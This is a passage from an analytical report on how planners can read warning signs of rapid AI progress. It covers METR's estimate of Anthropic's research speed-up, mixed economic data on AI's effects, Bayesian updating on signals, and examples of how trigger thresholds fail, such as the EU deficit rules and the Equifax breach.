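The central measurement is an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

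METR ruled out one obvious alternative explanation for the speed-up, faster growth in the computing power used for training. But it warned that the speed-up may not extend to messier work, or may look large only because Anthropic understated its earlier progress (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check why METR attributes so much of the speed-up to AI.

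Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows at its old pace, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of progress on methods rises with the square root of researchers' effective time, which must therefore have grown four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because the easiest discoveries are made first.

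If AI did half of researchers' work instantly, they would work twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up would mean that AI did 90 percent of the work. Even if researchers' time accounted for two thirds of progress on methods instead of half, the speed-up would be at least 2.8-fold and AI's share at least 64 percent. By this rough conversion, one company has already met RAND's second trigger. But Chan and Huamani also quote METR's view that AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Whether the trigger has been met depends on whether "substantially automated" allows for a person in charge.

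Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimate, but this is weak support for it. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

### What the economic figures show

The effects on the wider economy are much smaller. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June 2026, reviewed the evidence and found small and mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. The effect on productivity also looked small. The clearest effects were on investment and prices. Companies were spending heavily on data centres, and the price of memory chips and some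 other goods rose enough to raise overall inflation.

Adoption falls somewhere in between. Carollo and colleagues report that AI use is growing rapidly, but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Revenue has grown faster than such light use might suggest. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in the first months of 2026. A small number of heavy users could account for much of this growth.

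Growth in American output per hour is one outcome figure that does look like a sign of transformation. It rose from about 1.3 percent a year between 2013 and 2019 to 2.4 percent a year since 2022. Optimists attribute the rise partly to AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, attributes it mostly to firms that kept too many workers during the pandemic and have since let their workforces shrink.

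CSIS points out that output has grown no faster than before. Hours of work have grown more slowly, which raises output per hour even without new technology. In the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year. Productivity also jumped after the recessions of 2001 and 2009, because firms cut hours faster than output fell.

CSIS also compared industries using six measures of exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of the measures predicted where growth in hours worked had slowed since 2022 or where productivity growth had sped up. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept through 2021 did predict where growth in hours slowed.

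This is good evidence that AI did not cause the early part of the rise, but poor evidence about 2026, because the detailed industry figures stop in 2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own. Carollo and colleagues agree that the rise mostly began before generative AI spread, but think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. If CSIS's explanation is right, the gains should fade once firms return to normal hiring. If productivity keeps growing quickly while hours recover, that explanation will look much weaker.

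### Why the signs point different ways

The readings cover different periods. METR's data run to October 2026, four months after the Federal Reserve economists finished most of their work and almost two years after CSIS's industry figures end. The readings also cover different kinds of work, since AI improves fastest on tasks that a computer can check, and many jobs consist largely of other tasks.

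Even with perfectly current data, the signs could be mixed for years. A planner should expect fast progress in AI and small effects on the economy both at the start of a rapid transition, while firms are still learning to use the technology, and if tasks that resist automation will hold growth back for decades. Seeing this pattern is therefore little help in telling which is happening. Better evidence would be firms handing over whole jobs to AI instead of single tasks, or junior hiring falling mainly in occupations that AI can do.

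Planners don't have to resolve the disagreement before acting. A sign of new AI capabilities is enough reason to replace old encryption or to interview applicants instead of trusting their essays. The pension fund could start quarterly checks now, because they cost little, but leave its contribution rate alone until hiring or pay changes.

### How far a sign should change a forecast

A sign should change a forecast more if it would rarely appear without the event it warns of. The earlier formula for judging candidates by their papers also applies here, with *p* as the probability assigned to rapid AI progress before seeing the sign, *a* as the chance of seeing the sign if progress is rapid, and *b* as the chance of seeing it otherwise.

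Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent probability. If a warning sign would appear in 80 percent of rapid cases and 20 percent of others, seeing it raises that probability to about 39 percent. About 61 percent of such alarms would still be false, even though the sign is four times as likely in a rapid case, because rapid cases were rare to begin with. If the sign fails to appear by the date when planners would expect it, the probability drops to about 4 percent.

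That can be enough to settle a close decision. In the earlier comparison of three plans, which used the economists' probabilities, the staged plan beat the continuity plan by only about two points. After the sign appears, it leads by 18 points. If a second, independent sign of the same strength appears, the probability of the rapid scenario rises to 72 percent and the transformation plan becomes the best of the three.

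In practice, warning signs are seldom independent. Two test scores may rise because of the same new model, and if the second sign always accompanies the first, seeing both leaves the probability at 39 percent. Planners learn more from one capability sign and one adoption sign than from several test scores.

Nobody knows the true values of *a* and *b*, but planners can check their guesses against history. Productivity rose after the last two ordinary recessions that CSIS examined, so a rise in output per hour is common. If it appears in 60 percent of cases without rapid progress, seeing it raises the probability of rapid progress from 14 percent to only 18 percent.

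### How triggers fail

False alarms cost money, make people ignore the next alarm, and tempt governments to spend gains that never arrive. CSIS estimates that treating the whole recent rise in productivity as permanent when it isn't could add about $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over a decade.

People also move thresholds when acting on them becomes inconvenient. European Union rules limited government deficits to 3 percent of GDP. When France and Germany broke the limit, finance ministers voted in November 2003 to suspend the procedure that could have led to fines, and governments loosened the rules in 2005.

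Even if a threshold stays fixed, someone can understate the measurement compared with it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI making progress twice as fast. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version the company called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use that July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

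The August statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the uncertainty was far larger than the 0.03 gap, and the company assessing the figure was also the one that would have to respond to it. Planners can avoid these problems by deciding beforehand how to treat a range that straddles the threshold and by having an outsider make the assessment. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR see the private version.

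Some measures of AI progress become less useful as AI improves. RAND's report, written in early 2026, used the mathematics test FrontierMath as an example of problems on which AI remained well below experts. By September, AI scored so close to the maximum that the test could hardly register further progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Public data can also lag, because companies use models before releasing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the released models alone could still suggest a single jump followed by steady progress, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

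A trigger can also work as intended without anyone acting on it. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax emailed more than 400 staff about a serious flaw in software it used. The mailing list was out of date, so the message never reached the people who should have fixed one vulnerable system. Attackers used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people. Each warning therefore needs one named person who must respond to it, and a deputy who can step in.

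### Committing to a response in advance

Planners can avoid some of these failures by agreeing on a response before the sign appears. Doing so saves time and gives them less opportunity to explain the reading away. If the pension fund's trustees had already agreed what to do about a drop in hiring, they would not need six months to decide, and the longest response would fall from 24 months to 18.

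A response chosen in advance may no longer suit the situation. RAND's report warns against treating its indicators as "trip wires" for automatic action, because nobody can specify beforehand exactly which abilities will matter or what response they will require. It notes that AI has passed professional examinations and crossed other remarkable thresholds, but no single one caused a dramatic change in policy. The report's call for concrete triggers is consistent with this warning, because those triggers commit planners only to reconsider the plan.

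How much to commit depends on the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a response would save the fund $10 million if progress is rapid, and nothing otherwise. At a 39 percent probability of rapid progress, it would save $3.9 million on average. If the response costs $2 million, the trustees can make it automatic. If it costs $6 million, responding to every alarm would lose money on average, so they should commit only to an early meeting.

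As a middle option, the trustees could choose a default change that takes effect after 60 days unless they vote against it and record their reasons. They would keep their discretion, but inaction would no longer leave the plan unchanged. They should also write down what would show that the alarm was false. For instance, if hiring of young people returned to its old level for a year, the fund could reverse the change.
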